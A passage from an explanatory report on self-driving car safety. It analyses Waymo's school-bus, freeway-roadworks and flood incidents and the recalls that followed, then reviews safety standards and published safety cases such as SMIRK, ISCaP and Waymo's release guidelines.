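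The Austin counts up to January can't show whether the fix reduced the rate of violations. There were five further violations in eight weeks, compared with 1.5 a week earlier, but schools were closed for the holidays during part of that time. If they were open for six of the eight weeks, the old rate would have led to nine more violations on average, and a fleet that had not improved would have had five or fewer about 12% of the time.

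The reported violations suggest that the recalled fault was only one of several. Waymo linked 12 citations to it, so at least eight of the first 20 in Austin must have had another cause or one that Waymo had not established. Education Week (2026) reports nine violations in Atlanta since May 2025, a period that begins months before the August release. Waymo also said in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* that it had met with Austin ISD to collect data on "various light patterns and conditions". Such data would mainly help the perception system recognise when a bus's signals are on, so Waymo may have suspected a problem there too.

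### The remote assistant who answered "No"

The November fix could not have removed the cause of the violation on 12 January 2026. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account based partly on video. A bus had stopped to pick up students on a five-lane road in Austin just before 8 a.m., in clear, dry weather. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it.

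The car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove on past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

Five other vehicles passed the same bus. Three went by in the lane next to it after the Waymo car had stopped, and a fourth passed in the opposite direction before the assistant answered. The fifth had been behind the Waymo car and followed it. The human drivers did worse than the automated driving system at first, though the fifth driver might have stayed stopped if the Waymo car had.

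School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) overstates the evidence, because the NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. The human assistant's answer was clearly wrong, but the question arose only because the software was uncertain about flashing red lights in daylight. Waymo's design also let a single answer override a correct decision to stop.

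A stricter design could keep the car stopped until the assistant and the software both find that the signals are off. This would prevent some wrong answers from causing harm, but it could block traffic, because cars would wait longer behind ordinary buses that the software had misidentified. To choose between these designs, engineers need to know how often cars request help and how often assistants are wrong. When Senator Markey's office asked companies about their remote assistance, all of them refused to disclose how often their assistants intervene. Without that number, even a full list of the assistants' mistakes would not be enough to calculate an error rate.

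### The federal query and Waymo's reply

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether the remedy for an earlier recall was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA found most of the school-bus incidents it had counted happened after Waymo completed the November 2025 update. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) adds that the total count is confidential in the agency's filing, and that opening a query does not mean NHTSA has found that the fix failed.

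Most of the incidents came after the fix, so the fix did not end the problem. It may still have reduced the rate of incidents, because the period after it was much longer than the period before. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there were ten incidents a month for two months before the fix and three a month for ten months after it. Then 60% of the incidents would have come after the fix, even though it had cut the rate by 70%.

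Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March. If correct, this is good evidence of later progress. Excluding the summer, there were about 20 weeks of school between the end of March and early November. If Austin's cameras and reviewers worked as before, 20 weeks without a violation would put the rate there below about 0.15 a week at 95% confidence, a tenth of the rate in autumn 2025. Waymo's statement is compatible with NHTSA's finding, because most of the later incidents could have happened between November and March.

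Citations undercount violations, though, because each one requires a camera or a police officer, and someone to review the evidence. Waymo's statement is therefore little evidence of how often violations occur in districts with neither cameras nor regular patrols.

When Waymo announced the recall in December 2025, it said it believed the November update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Human drivers set a low standard. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* reports that Austin ISD had mailed more than 6,700 school-bus citations since August 2025, or about 350 for each of the 19 violations by Waymo's cars.

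Whether that is good depends on Waymo's share of the vehicles that meet stopped buses. If its share was one in 100, its cars passed buses illegally less than a third as often as other vehicles, but if it was one in 1,000, they did so nearly three times as often. The average for human drivers may also be the wrong standard, since most of them presumably stop, and a company that knows about a fault can correct it in every car.

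### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars have repeatedly driven into roadworks on freeways, despite three rounds of measures to stop it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers the first 13 cases. On 11 April 2026, one car in Phoenix drove past signs for a closed ramp and into a planned construction zone, and five more cars did the same on 19 April. According to Waymo's report, the cars did not recognise the signs. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved the information its cars receive about closures and their response to it.

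On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. Waymo said the software may have put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, or may have failed to recognise the construction zone. These faults need different corrections, but the report joins them with "and/or", so it is unclear how many of the seven cases were perception failures.

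The June remedy addressed both. It improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority over other hazards, and made cars slow down when they detect they may be in one. Waymo also let remote assistance do more after a car has entered a zone. Freeway trips resumed on 25 June, and every driverless car had the new software by 29 June.

Waymo cars began entering closed lanes again in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight such incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The next day, a car tried to overtake police who were slowing all traffic on a freeway, and briefly drove onto the shoulder before they blocked its way. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that three of the construction-zone entries happened near Burlingame, south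 of San Francisco.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering work zones where people and equipment were present. Waymo soon stopped freeway trips nationwide and recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. At the end of November, it was still working on a final fix. The company reported no collisions or injuries and described the circumstances as unusual.

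Roadworks are common, but their layouts vary greatly, which may be why the June remedy did not last. A car can learn that a line of cones closes a lane and still fail when the cones are widely spaced or a truck hides some of them. Nobody outside Waymo can tell whether the remedy reduced the rate of entries, because the company has not published how many freeway miles its cars drove or how many closures they encountered before and after June.

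Twelve of the first 13 entries are for incidents on just two days. Cars that run the same software are likely to fail in the same place, as the two that hit the same towed pickup did. A badly marked closure might catch a few distracted human drivers, but it may catch every passing car in a robotaxi fleet until somebody intervenes. For the same reason, the 13 entries provide less information about the variety of failures than 13 unrelated incidents would.

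Waymo issued another recall on the same day, for junctions where police or other emergency staff direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. The car seems to have stopped applying the instructions once it could no longer detect the officer. Waymo completed that update on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

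### A flood that the car detected

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40-mile-per-hour speed limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) says that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. The report describes the defect as slowing but not stopping after detecting such water on higher-speed roads.

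This would pass a test of the perception system, because the software detected the flood in time for the car to slow down. The failure was the decision to continue. Waymo's report doesn't explain that decision, but stopping on a fast road is also risky, and most wet patches are shallow, so a car that stopped for every possible flood would often stop unnecessarily. Slowing down is a reasonable compromise for a puddle, but it doesn't help once the water is deep enough to make the car lose control.

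An out-of-distribution detector would probably not have helped either, because the car already had a more specific warning than such a detector gives.

Waymo responded the same day by using weather data and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads when and where the risk of flooding was raised. When NHTSA acknowledged the recall that May, it listed this as an interim remedy and noted that the final one was still in development. The interim measure protects cars only from floods that Waymo can anticipate, and a weather forecast would not predict a flood from a burst water main.

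### Perception, prediction or priorities

The table sorts the cases by the step that failed. Where the official explanation is incomplete, the classification is a judgement.

| Case | Detected before the failure | Main failure | Was unfamiliarity a cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe | Pedestrian, with wrong labels | Classification and prediction | Partly |
| Cruise, articulated bus | Bus | Prediction | Partly |
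| Cruise, dragging | The impact, but not the person under the car | Perception | Probably |
| Waymo, towed pickup | Pickup | Prediction | Yes |
| Waymo, utility pole | Pole | Priorities | Doubtful |
| Waymo, gates and chains | Unclear | Probably perception | Possibly |
| School buses, autumn 2025 | Bus | Prediction and priorities | No |
| School bus, 12 January 2026 | Bus, with doubt about its signals | Remote assistant's answer | Doubtful |
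| Roadworks, Phoenix | Closure signs not recognised | Perception | Possibly |
| Roadworks, Bay Area | Unclear | Perception, priorities or both | Possibly |
| San Antonio flood | Water | Priorities | Doubtful |

In most of these cases the car detected the object but then handled it badly. A higher detection rate would not have prevented cars from driving past school buses in the autumn of 2025 or kept the car in San Antonio out of the water. A safety case therefore also needs evidence about what the car does after a correct detection, including when two sensible rules conflict.

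This does not mean perception is the smaller problem overall, because a company that searches its logs for cars passing school buses will find those that detected the bus and drove on, but overlook any that failed to detect it.

The categories are also less distinct than they appear in the table. The Tempe software predicted badly because its labels kept changing, which was a perception error. In Austin, the perception system was uncertain about the signals, and a human's answer made that uncertainty dangerous. Koopman's stop-sign example also blurs the categories, since the software can detect every object in the scene correctly and still misunderstand what they mean together.

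Some crashes may involve no software fault. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car near a school in Santa Monica hit a child who had run into the street from behind a double-parked SUV. According to NHTSA, it was drop-off time, other children and a crossing guard were nearby, and Waymo reported minor injuries. The car's sensors cannot see through an SUV. How slowly a car should drive past a school when parked vehicles block its view is again a matter of priorities.

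### What happens when companies fix one fault at a time

In the calculation with 100 kinds of surprise, developers make the car nearly safe by fixing each kind the first time it appears. School buses and roadworks are far too common to belong to the extreme tail, so they should have been among the easiest to deal with, but problems with both came back after a fix.

One reason is that the same kind of failure can have several causes. Waymo's cars passed school buses because of a rule about priority vehicles and a wrong answer from Michigan, and probably for other reasons too, although a parent or a regulator would see a single fault. Removing one cause leaves the rest, so an engineer who sees a simulated car wait correctly in the recorded cases may conclude too early that the problem is solved.

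Updates can also create faults. The August 2025 release presumably improved predictions overall, since Waymo chose to deploy it, but it made an existing rule dangerous around school buses. A calculation that assumes each fix permanently reduces the number of remaining faults omits this effect. If every hundred fixes introduce even a few new faults, the risk eventually stops falling at some level above zero.

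Fixing faults one at a time still has value. Waymo's recalls over school buses, floods and freeways do not concern towed pickups or utility poles. This is consistent with the fixes for those two hazards having worked, but such encounters are too rare for it to be strong evidence. Developers also get several attempts to fix a common fault. If each attempt has a 70% chance of working, the chance that the fault remains after three is less than 3%. But if a hazard occurs once in a billion miles, developers may never learn that their first fix failed.

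Restricting where the cars drive reduces the number of encounters with a hazard in the risk sum, but leaves the miss rate and the car's response unchanged. Waymo could therefore remove the danger to freeway workers within days, without knowing why its cars entered closed lanes. The danger returns when the restriction ends, as it did after June, so lifting a restriction requires evidence that the fix works. A safety case could state in advance how many closures the new software must pass correctly. By the 3/n rule, 300 varied closures without an error would support a failure rate below 1% per closure, which may still be too high for a fleet that encounters thousands of closures.

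### How cases come to light

Austin's school district counted the violations only after the Atlanta case prompted it to review its bus footage. Its drivers had reported none, an assistant police chief explains in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. Many districts have no cameras on their buses, so Koopman argues in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that the recorded violations are a small part of the total. That is likely, but nobody can estimate the total from the recorded violations alone.

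Even for the known cases, the totals differ. Austin ISD counted 24 violations by mid-January 2026, Waymo linked 12 citations to the recalled fault, and NHTSA's public filing of November 2026 lists eight citations from the district. These totals measure different things, and none of them is a failure rate.

Calculating a failure rate requires the number of stopped school buses that Waymo's cars encountered. If the cars in Austin had encountered 1,000 by mid-January, 24 violations would be a failure rate of 2.4%, compared with 0.024% for 100,000 encounters. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its cars had encountered a stopped school bus, and what part remote assistance played in deciding whether a car could go. The recall report doesn't give the number of encounters.

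If Waymo's cars sometimes pass a school bus without recognising it, a failure rate based on the company's own logs would be too low. School districts use cameras on the buses to catch vehicles that fail to stop, and these cameras do not depend on Waymo's perception system. If a district also counted the Waymo cars that did stop, it could calculate a failure rate without any data from the company.

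## Published safety cases and standards

A car's failure rate around school buses shows whether it is safe enough only if someone has decided what rate is acceptable. Safety standards describe how developers should make and justify such decisions, and a few companies have published parts of their safety arguments.

### Known and unknown scenarios

The car industry divides hazards between two international standards. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a camera that stops sending images. ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but can't cope with a situation, such as a detector that never learned to recognise a person lying down. It also covers foreseeable misuse, but not deliberate attacks.

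ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether the system behaves dangerously in them.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A pedestrian in ordinary clothes by day, whom the car detects | A pedestrian in reflective strips at night, whom tests show the car misses |
| Unknown | An unrecorded kind of debris that the car would avoid | An unrecorded kind of debris that the car would hit |

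*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) outlines how developers shrink two groups of hazardous scenarios, the known and the unknown. They look for conditions that could trigger dangerous behaviour, change the design where the risk is too high, and run verification tests on the known hazardous scenarios. During validation, they search for unknown ones, for example by driving on public roads, and each one they find becomes a known scenario that engineers can work on. Finally, they estimate how likely the car is to encounter a hazardous scenario that they still haven't found, and change the design again if that risk is too high.

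The argument about unknown hazards depends on how rarely new ones turn up. In ISO 21448, the acceptance criterion is the level of risk that developers will accept, and the validation target is the value they must reach to show that they have met it. For example, if the criterion is less than one new hazardous scenario per million miles, the 3/n rule gives a target of three million miles without finding one. The standard leaves the acceptable rate to the developers. They also have to notice new hazards when they occur. A car may fail to detect a person at the side of the road and drive past without incident, and unless somebody reviews the recording, those miles will count as evidence of safety.

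### Exposure ratings and acceptance targets

ISO 26262 accounts for base rates through an exposure rating, which engineers combine with ratings for severity and controllability to get a level from A to D. The level sets how rigorous development must be. For the most severe and least controllable hazards, the level is D if the situation arises on almost every drive and A if most drivers encounter it less than once a year.

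It makes sense to spend more effort on common dangers, but a rating based on one driver's experience can mislead a fleet operator. If a driver encounters a situation once in ten years, or about every 130,000 miles, a fleet that drives four million miles a week will encounter it about 31 times a week. The risk per mile is the same, but the operator should expect the situation and can measure how its cars handle it.

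ISO/TS 5083, a 2025 specification for the design and testing of automated driving systems, deals with acceptance more directly. A draft quoted in Favarò and colleagues' 2023 paper calls for explicit acceptance criteria for each known source of harm within the operational design domain. Unknown sources still need an estimate like the one in ISO 21448.

European Union Regulation 2022/1426, on approving fully automated vehicles, suggests an overall figure of one death per 10 million hours of operation. This is 5.5 times lower than the American human rate in Lala's slides. The EU figure covers every cause of death, so perception errors may account for only part of it, and rare objects for only part of that.

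### Data, monitoring and surprises

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends the two older standards to artificial intelligence in road vehicles. Developers must derive safety requirements for the AI component, analyse how faults or gaps in a data set could lead to a hazard, and keep checking the component after release. A group of pedestrians missing from the data set is therefore a possible safety defect, even if the average test score is high.

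UL 4600 lists topics that a safety case must address rather than setting a test to pass. It also calls for developers to attach measurements, called safety performance indicators, to their claims. If cars fail to detect pedestrians more often than a claim allows, the claim is false even if nobody has been hurt. Koopman, a principal author of UL 4600, has long argued that companies should treat surprises on the road as evidence about risks they have not yet found.

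The UN rules adopted in June 2026 go further than a voluntary standard by requiring manufacturers seeking approval to submit a safety case, monitor their vehicles in service and report safety problems. Each country decides whether to apply the rules. American federal law also defines vehicle safety as protection against unreasonable risk, but has manufacturers certify their own vehicles. In 2021, Waymo proposed that regulation of automated driving should start with companies certifying their own detailed safety cases, according to the 2023 paper by Favarò and colleagues.

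### A complete safety case for a simulated car

Companies rarely publish a whole safety case, but Borg and colleagues published one for the perception software in SMIRK, an experimental pedestrian emergency-braking system that runs only in a simulator. When SMIRK's radar detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If the network finds one, an out-of-distribution detector and a set of simple rules must both accept the result before the car brakes.

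The operational design domain is limited to a country road in clear daylight, with a speed limit of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line. The requirements include only upright people, so the safety argument does not cover a person lying in the road.

The safety case follows AMLAS, a method from the University of York for assuring machine learning in autonomous systems. AMLAS has six stages. Engineers define what the learned component contributes to the vehicle's safety, turn this into requirements for the component, and show that the data suit those requirements. They then justify how they trained the model, have an independent team test it on data not used to develop it, and test it again inside the complete system. These stages produce 34 pieces of evidence, including documents and data sets, which the engineers link to safety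 claims in diagrams.

The top claim in SMIRK's safety case is that the component meets its safety requirements within the operational design domain. The main numerical requirements are to detect at least 93% of pedestrians within 80 metres and to miss no more than 7% within 50 metres, counted image by image. Borg and colleagues took the 93% from an example in the AMLAS guidance and checked that it worked in their simulator. They did not derive it from an acceptable crash rate, so the safety case doesn't show how many crashes a 7% miss rate would cause.

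AMLAS requires data to be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. To be complete, SMIRK's images had to show people from every angle, at distances from 10 to 100 metres and at speeds up to 15 km/h, including people partly out of view. The developers selected eight people and five simple shapes, such as cones and cubes, from the simulator's catalogue. They could check that the images were complete because the catalogue contained every person who might appear, but no such catalogue exists for a real road.

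Borg and colleagues also had to decide how common children should be in their data. People under 20 made up 27% of those in Swedish pedestrian accidents but 12% of those killed. The researchers based the data on deaths, with some adjustment for women, so one of the eight pedestrian figures is a child. Using all accidents would have given children about twice the weight.

In the final tests, SMIRK braked in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres from the car. SMIRK never braked for a simple shape. Borg and colleagues concluded that SMIRK met all its requirements.

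### The cost of the out-of-distribution safeguard

SMIRK's out-of-distribution detector is an autoencoder that flags images it cannot reconstruct well. Borg and colleagues tested the pedestrian network with and without the detector on an internal image set, which the developers used in their own testing, and a verification set, which an independent team used. The table shows the number of errors within 80 metres.

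| Test images | Safeguard | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | No | 444 | 173 |
| Internal | Yes | 13 | 193 |
| Verification | No | 330 | 210 |
| Verification | Yes | 23 | 2,972 |

On the internal images, the safeguard removed nearly all the false alarms but caused 20 more misses. On the verification images, it caused 2,762 more misses, all within 50 metres of the car. Of these, 92% came from the only adult man in the verification images, a construction worker. The training images contained two men in other clothes and one woman, but no construction worker. The network alone had a miss rate of 0.08% for the worker, but the safeguard rejected him so often that the rate rose to 3.8%.

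The safeguard thus rejected input unlike the training data, as its designers intended. However, it checks only objects that the network has already identified as pedestrians, so it can cancel braking but never cause it. Once the safeguard rejects an object, SMIRK ignores that object for the rest of the encounter. Under the safety case, this is acceptable because a human driver remains in control and can brake, but the same response to an unfamiliar person would be dangerous in a driverless car.

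One requirement limits misses that cluster in time by allowing, as written, no more than 1% of five-image sequences to contain two or more misses. With the safeguard, 2.3% of sequences did. The results table compares this with a limit of 3% and counts it as a pass. Readers can find the discrepancy because the whole safety case is public, which is a strong argument for publishing such details.

Whether the network meets the false-alarm requirement, at most 0.1% of images, depends on the mix of objects in the images. About 97% of the verification images show a pedestrian. Without the safeguard, the false-alarm rate is 0.21% over all images within 80 metres, but nearly 3% over those that show a simple shape. A car on a real road would encounter far more harmless objects than pedestrians in its path, so the same network could give many more false alarms per image.

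The verification set contains 208,884 images, but they show only three people and two shapes. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that simulated scenes contain little of the variety a real camera would record. They describe SMIRK as a demonstration that must never be used in a real car. Their industrial partners were still so worried about liability that the project removed most traces of who had contributed what.

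### Linking misses to crashes

*The missing link* proposes a template, ISCaP, that connects the crash rate accepted for the vehicle to the miss rates allowed for perception, a step missing from SMIRK's argument. For each hazard, engineers multiply upper limits on three rates: how often the dangerous situation arises, how often a dangerous sequence of perception errors occurs in it, and how often that sequence leads to a crash. They then add the results for all the hazards, plus an allowance for any the analysis left out.

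In the paper's example, a car whose lidar scans ten times a second approaches a stopped vehicle at 40 km/h. The tracking software loses the stopped vehicle after nine missed scans, and five more without braking can make a crash unavoidable. A dangerous sequence therefore needs at least 14 misses in the 55 scans of the approach. If misses are independent, the probability of this can be calculated from the miss rate per scan.

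| Scene | Scans tested | Measured miss rate | Upper limit used | Chance of a dangerous sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,479 | 5.2% | 6.7% | 1 in 87,000 |
| Crowded | 67 | 4.5% | 11.0% | 1 in 490 |

When scenes are weighted by how common they are, the chance is at most about 1 in 10,000 per approach. Crowded scenes contribute 89% of this limit, although they are rare and the detector's measured performance was no worse in them. The limit is high because the test included only 67 scans of crowded scenes, so testing more of them is probably the easiest way to lower the calculated risk.

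The template's final result is a probability of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per scan. If there is one stopped vehicle every 500 metres, as the example assumes, this means up to one crash per 5,000 km. This is a cautious upper limit because the calculation counts every dangerous sequence as a crash. But it would be far too high for a car on public roads, and it covers only one hazard.

The calculated limit is too low for rare objects because it assumes that misses are independent. *The missing link* acknowledges that a detector that misses an unusual vehicle once will probably keep missing it. If one stopped vehicle in 1,000 were unusual enough to be missed in every scan, the chance of a dangerous sequence would be at least 1 in 1,000, ten times the calculated limit. The paper proposes separate calculations for typical and unusual vehicles, which would require estimating how common the unusual ones are.

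The paper suggests using American crash statistics to set the allowance for hazards outside the analysis. A standard list of scenarios covers 99.4% of reported crashes involving cars and other light vehicles, so the allowance could be based on the remaining 0.6%. The paper notes that this assumes automated cars crash in the same ways as cars driven by people. Waymo's cars have repeatedly entered closed freeway lanes, which is a reason to doubt that assumption.

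### Waymo's release guidelines

Waymo's argument covers the whole service, including driving, remote assistance and maintenance. Waymo judges each new release against twelve criteria and combines the results qualitatively, rather than adding all the risks into one number. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, say that such a total is not currently achievable for a system with so many different sources of harm.

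Some of Waymo's criteria concern processes, such as whether engineers have finished a hazard analysis or dealt with known bugs. Others concern performance. Waymo compares the predicted collision rate with an adjusted rate for human drivers, and compares the car's reactions in simulated conflicts with those of a model of an attentive driver. A separate criterion covers unnecessary stops and slowdowns, which many false alarms would cause.

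The criterion most relevant to rare events is the high-severity assessment. Waymo uses it to assess whether it has covered the foreseeable scenarios with a high potential for injury, how the car performs in them, and how confident the company is that few remain undiscovered. One measure of that confidence is the rate at which new scenarios of this kind are found, which is the same idea as the Good-Turing estimate. A falling rate would be good evidence that the set of undiscovered high-severity scenarios is shrinking. Waymo does not publish the rate or its rule for deciding whether a scenario is new.

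The guidelines also give priority to the more frequent scenarios of this kind, with the cut-off given only as "X%". A cut-off makes sensible use of limited time, but it can exclude a heavy tail of rare scenarios. In Koopman's long-list example, each of the 100,000 kinds of surprise makes up 0.001% of the total, so even a 0.01% cut-off would exclude them all. Grouping similar scenarios reduces this problem, and Waymo sorts them by type of conflict.

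The guidelines don't include any of the other numerical targets either. Favarò and colleagues write that industry and regulators should first agree on which measures to use. In an accompanying post, Waymo (2025) says that the industry has no consensus on how to build the case for deployment. This explains why there is no common threshold, but Waymo could still publish the threshold it uses itself.

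### Restricting where and how much the cars drive

Waymo's approval process also determines where and how far the cars may drive. The company can leave a condition such as dense fog out of the operational design domain, introduce a release gradually, cap the fleet's total mileage and divide that mileage among cities. These measures limit exposure, so they work even when nobody knows the exact miss rate. If engineers could show only that serious crashes occur less than once per 20 million miles, a cap of one million miles would keep the expected number of such crashes below 0.05.

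Dividing the mileage among cities accounts for differences in how often conditions occur, which a single written domain would not show. Favarò and colleagues give the example of rain that is within the approved limits but more common in one city than another. Waymo can allow fewer miles in the wetter city until it has better evidence.

In California, the domain is also a legal limit. A Waymo filing with the state's Public Utilities Commission includes a description and map of the domain that the Department of Motor Vehicles approved on 21 November 2025. But unexpected objects, such as a fallen tree, can still appear inside the mapped area. Restricting the domain works best for conditions that the company can predict or the car can recognise, such as freeways and snow.

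Hodge and colleagues say that out-of-distribution detectors in a safety case should help the vehicle recognise both when it has left its operational design domain, where the safety claims no longer apply, and when it meets something inside the domain that the model has not learned. SMIRK's developers found that an autoencoder that examined the whole image showed promise at noticing nightfall or heavy fog, but could not distinguish simple shapes from pedestrians. Their final version examines only the area around the detected object, so it may not notice that the whole scene has changed.

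### Aurora's published claims

Aurora, an American developer of driverless trucks, shows the structure of its safety argument more clearly than Waymo does but explains less about how it tests its vehicles. Its framework starts from the claim that the vehicle is acceptably safe and divides this into claims that it is proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy, each of which is divided into more specific claims.

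*The missing link* criticises the 2021 version of the framework because even its most detailed claims are general, such as one about whether the engineering process is suitable for safety-critical design. Such a claim is worth checking, but it doesn't lead to a permitted miss rate for a tyre on a motorway. The criticism also applies to Waymo's published criteria, because they state no permitted miss rate for any object. Both companies may have such figures in their internal safety cases.

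### Confirmation bias and undisclosed evidence

Nancy Leveson, a system-safety researcher at MIT, has warned that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. Engineers who must argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, especially if they write the argument after finishing the design. Favarò and colleagues acknowledged this concern in 2023 and replied that Waymo had made its methods public, and that the safety experts who wrote the safety case had not developed those methods. A separate reviewer inside the company checks it for bias.

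These measures should help, because an engineer who did not design a test has less reason to defend it. Publishing the method in advance also makes it harder to change the rules after a bad result. But all the people involved work for Waymo, and outsiders cannot check whether the company followed its method without seeing the results. Favarò and colleagues say the 2023 paper is about methods, not results. Waymo's public crash data partly fill this gap, but they contain too few severe crashes to confirm claims about rare hazards. Gatik, another American developer of driverless trucks, has committed to having its safety determination validated.

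SMIRK's developers counted every requirement as met, but readers can see the problem with the construction worker only because the breakdown by group is public. A company could publish similar breakdowns, with the number of examples in each group, without releasing its software or recordings.

### Arguments that go out of date

Each new software release can invalidate evidence from the one before. Waymo therefore repeats its readiness review for each release, using new tests and any earlier driving data that its engineers still consider relevant. Under ISCaP, developers who retrain a detector have to measure its error rates again, but they can keep most of the argument about traffic situations and their frequency. This saves work as long as the new detector doesn't fail in ways that the old analysis left out.

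A review before release can also miss a fault, as happened with the August 2025 update that sent cars past school buses. Companies therefore need to test their claims in service. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes monitoring that compares the cars' performance after release with the measures used to approve the release. Under the 2025 guidelines, Waymo can suspend part or all of its service if it discovers a new risk. Hodge and colleagues add that a vehicle should log any violation of its safety requirements, and that developers should plan how to respond to each kind of alert.

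Such monitoring can correct a safety case only if the case states which result would prove a claim wrong. Suppose a company claims that its cars wrongly enter fewer than one in 1,000 closed lanes, and the fleet then encounters 2,000 closures. If the claim were true, six or more wrong entries would occur less than 2% of the time, so the company could agree beforehand to withdraw the claim if six occurred. It would also need an independent count of the closures, for example from the road authority's records.
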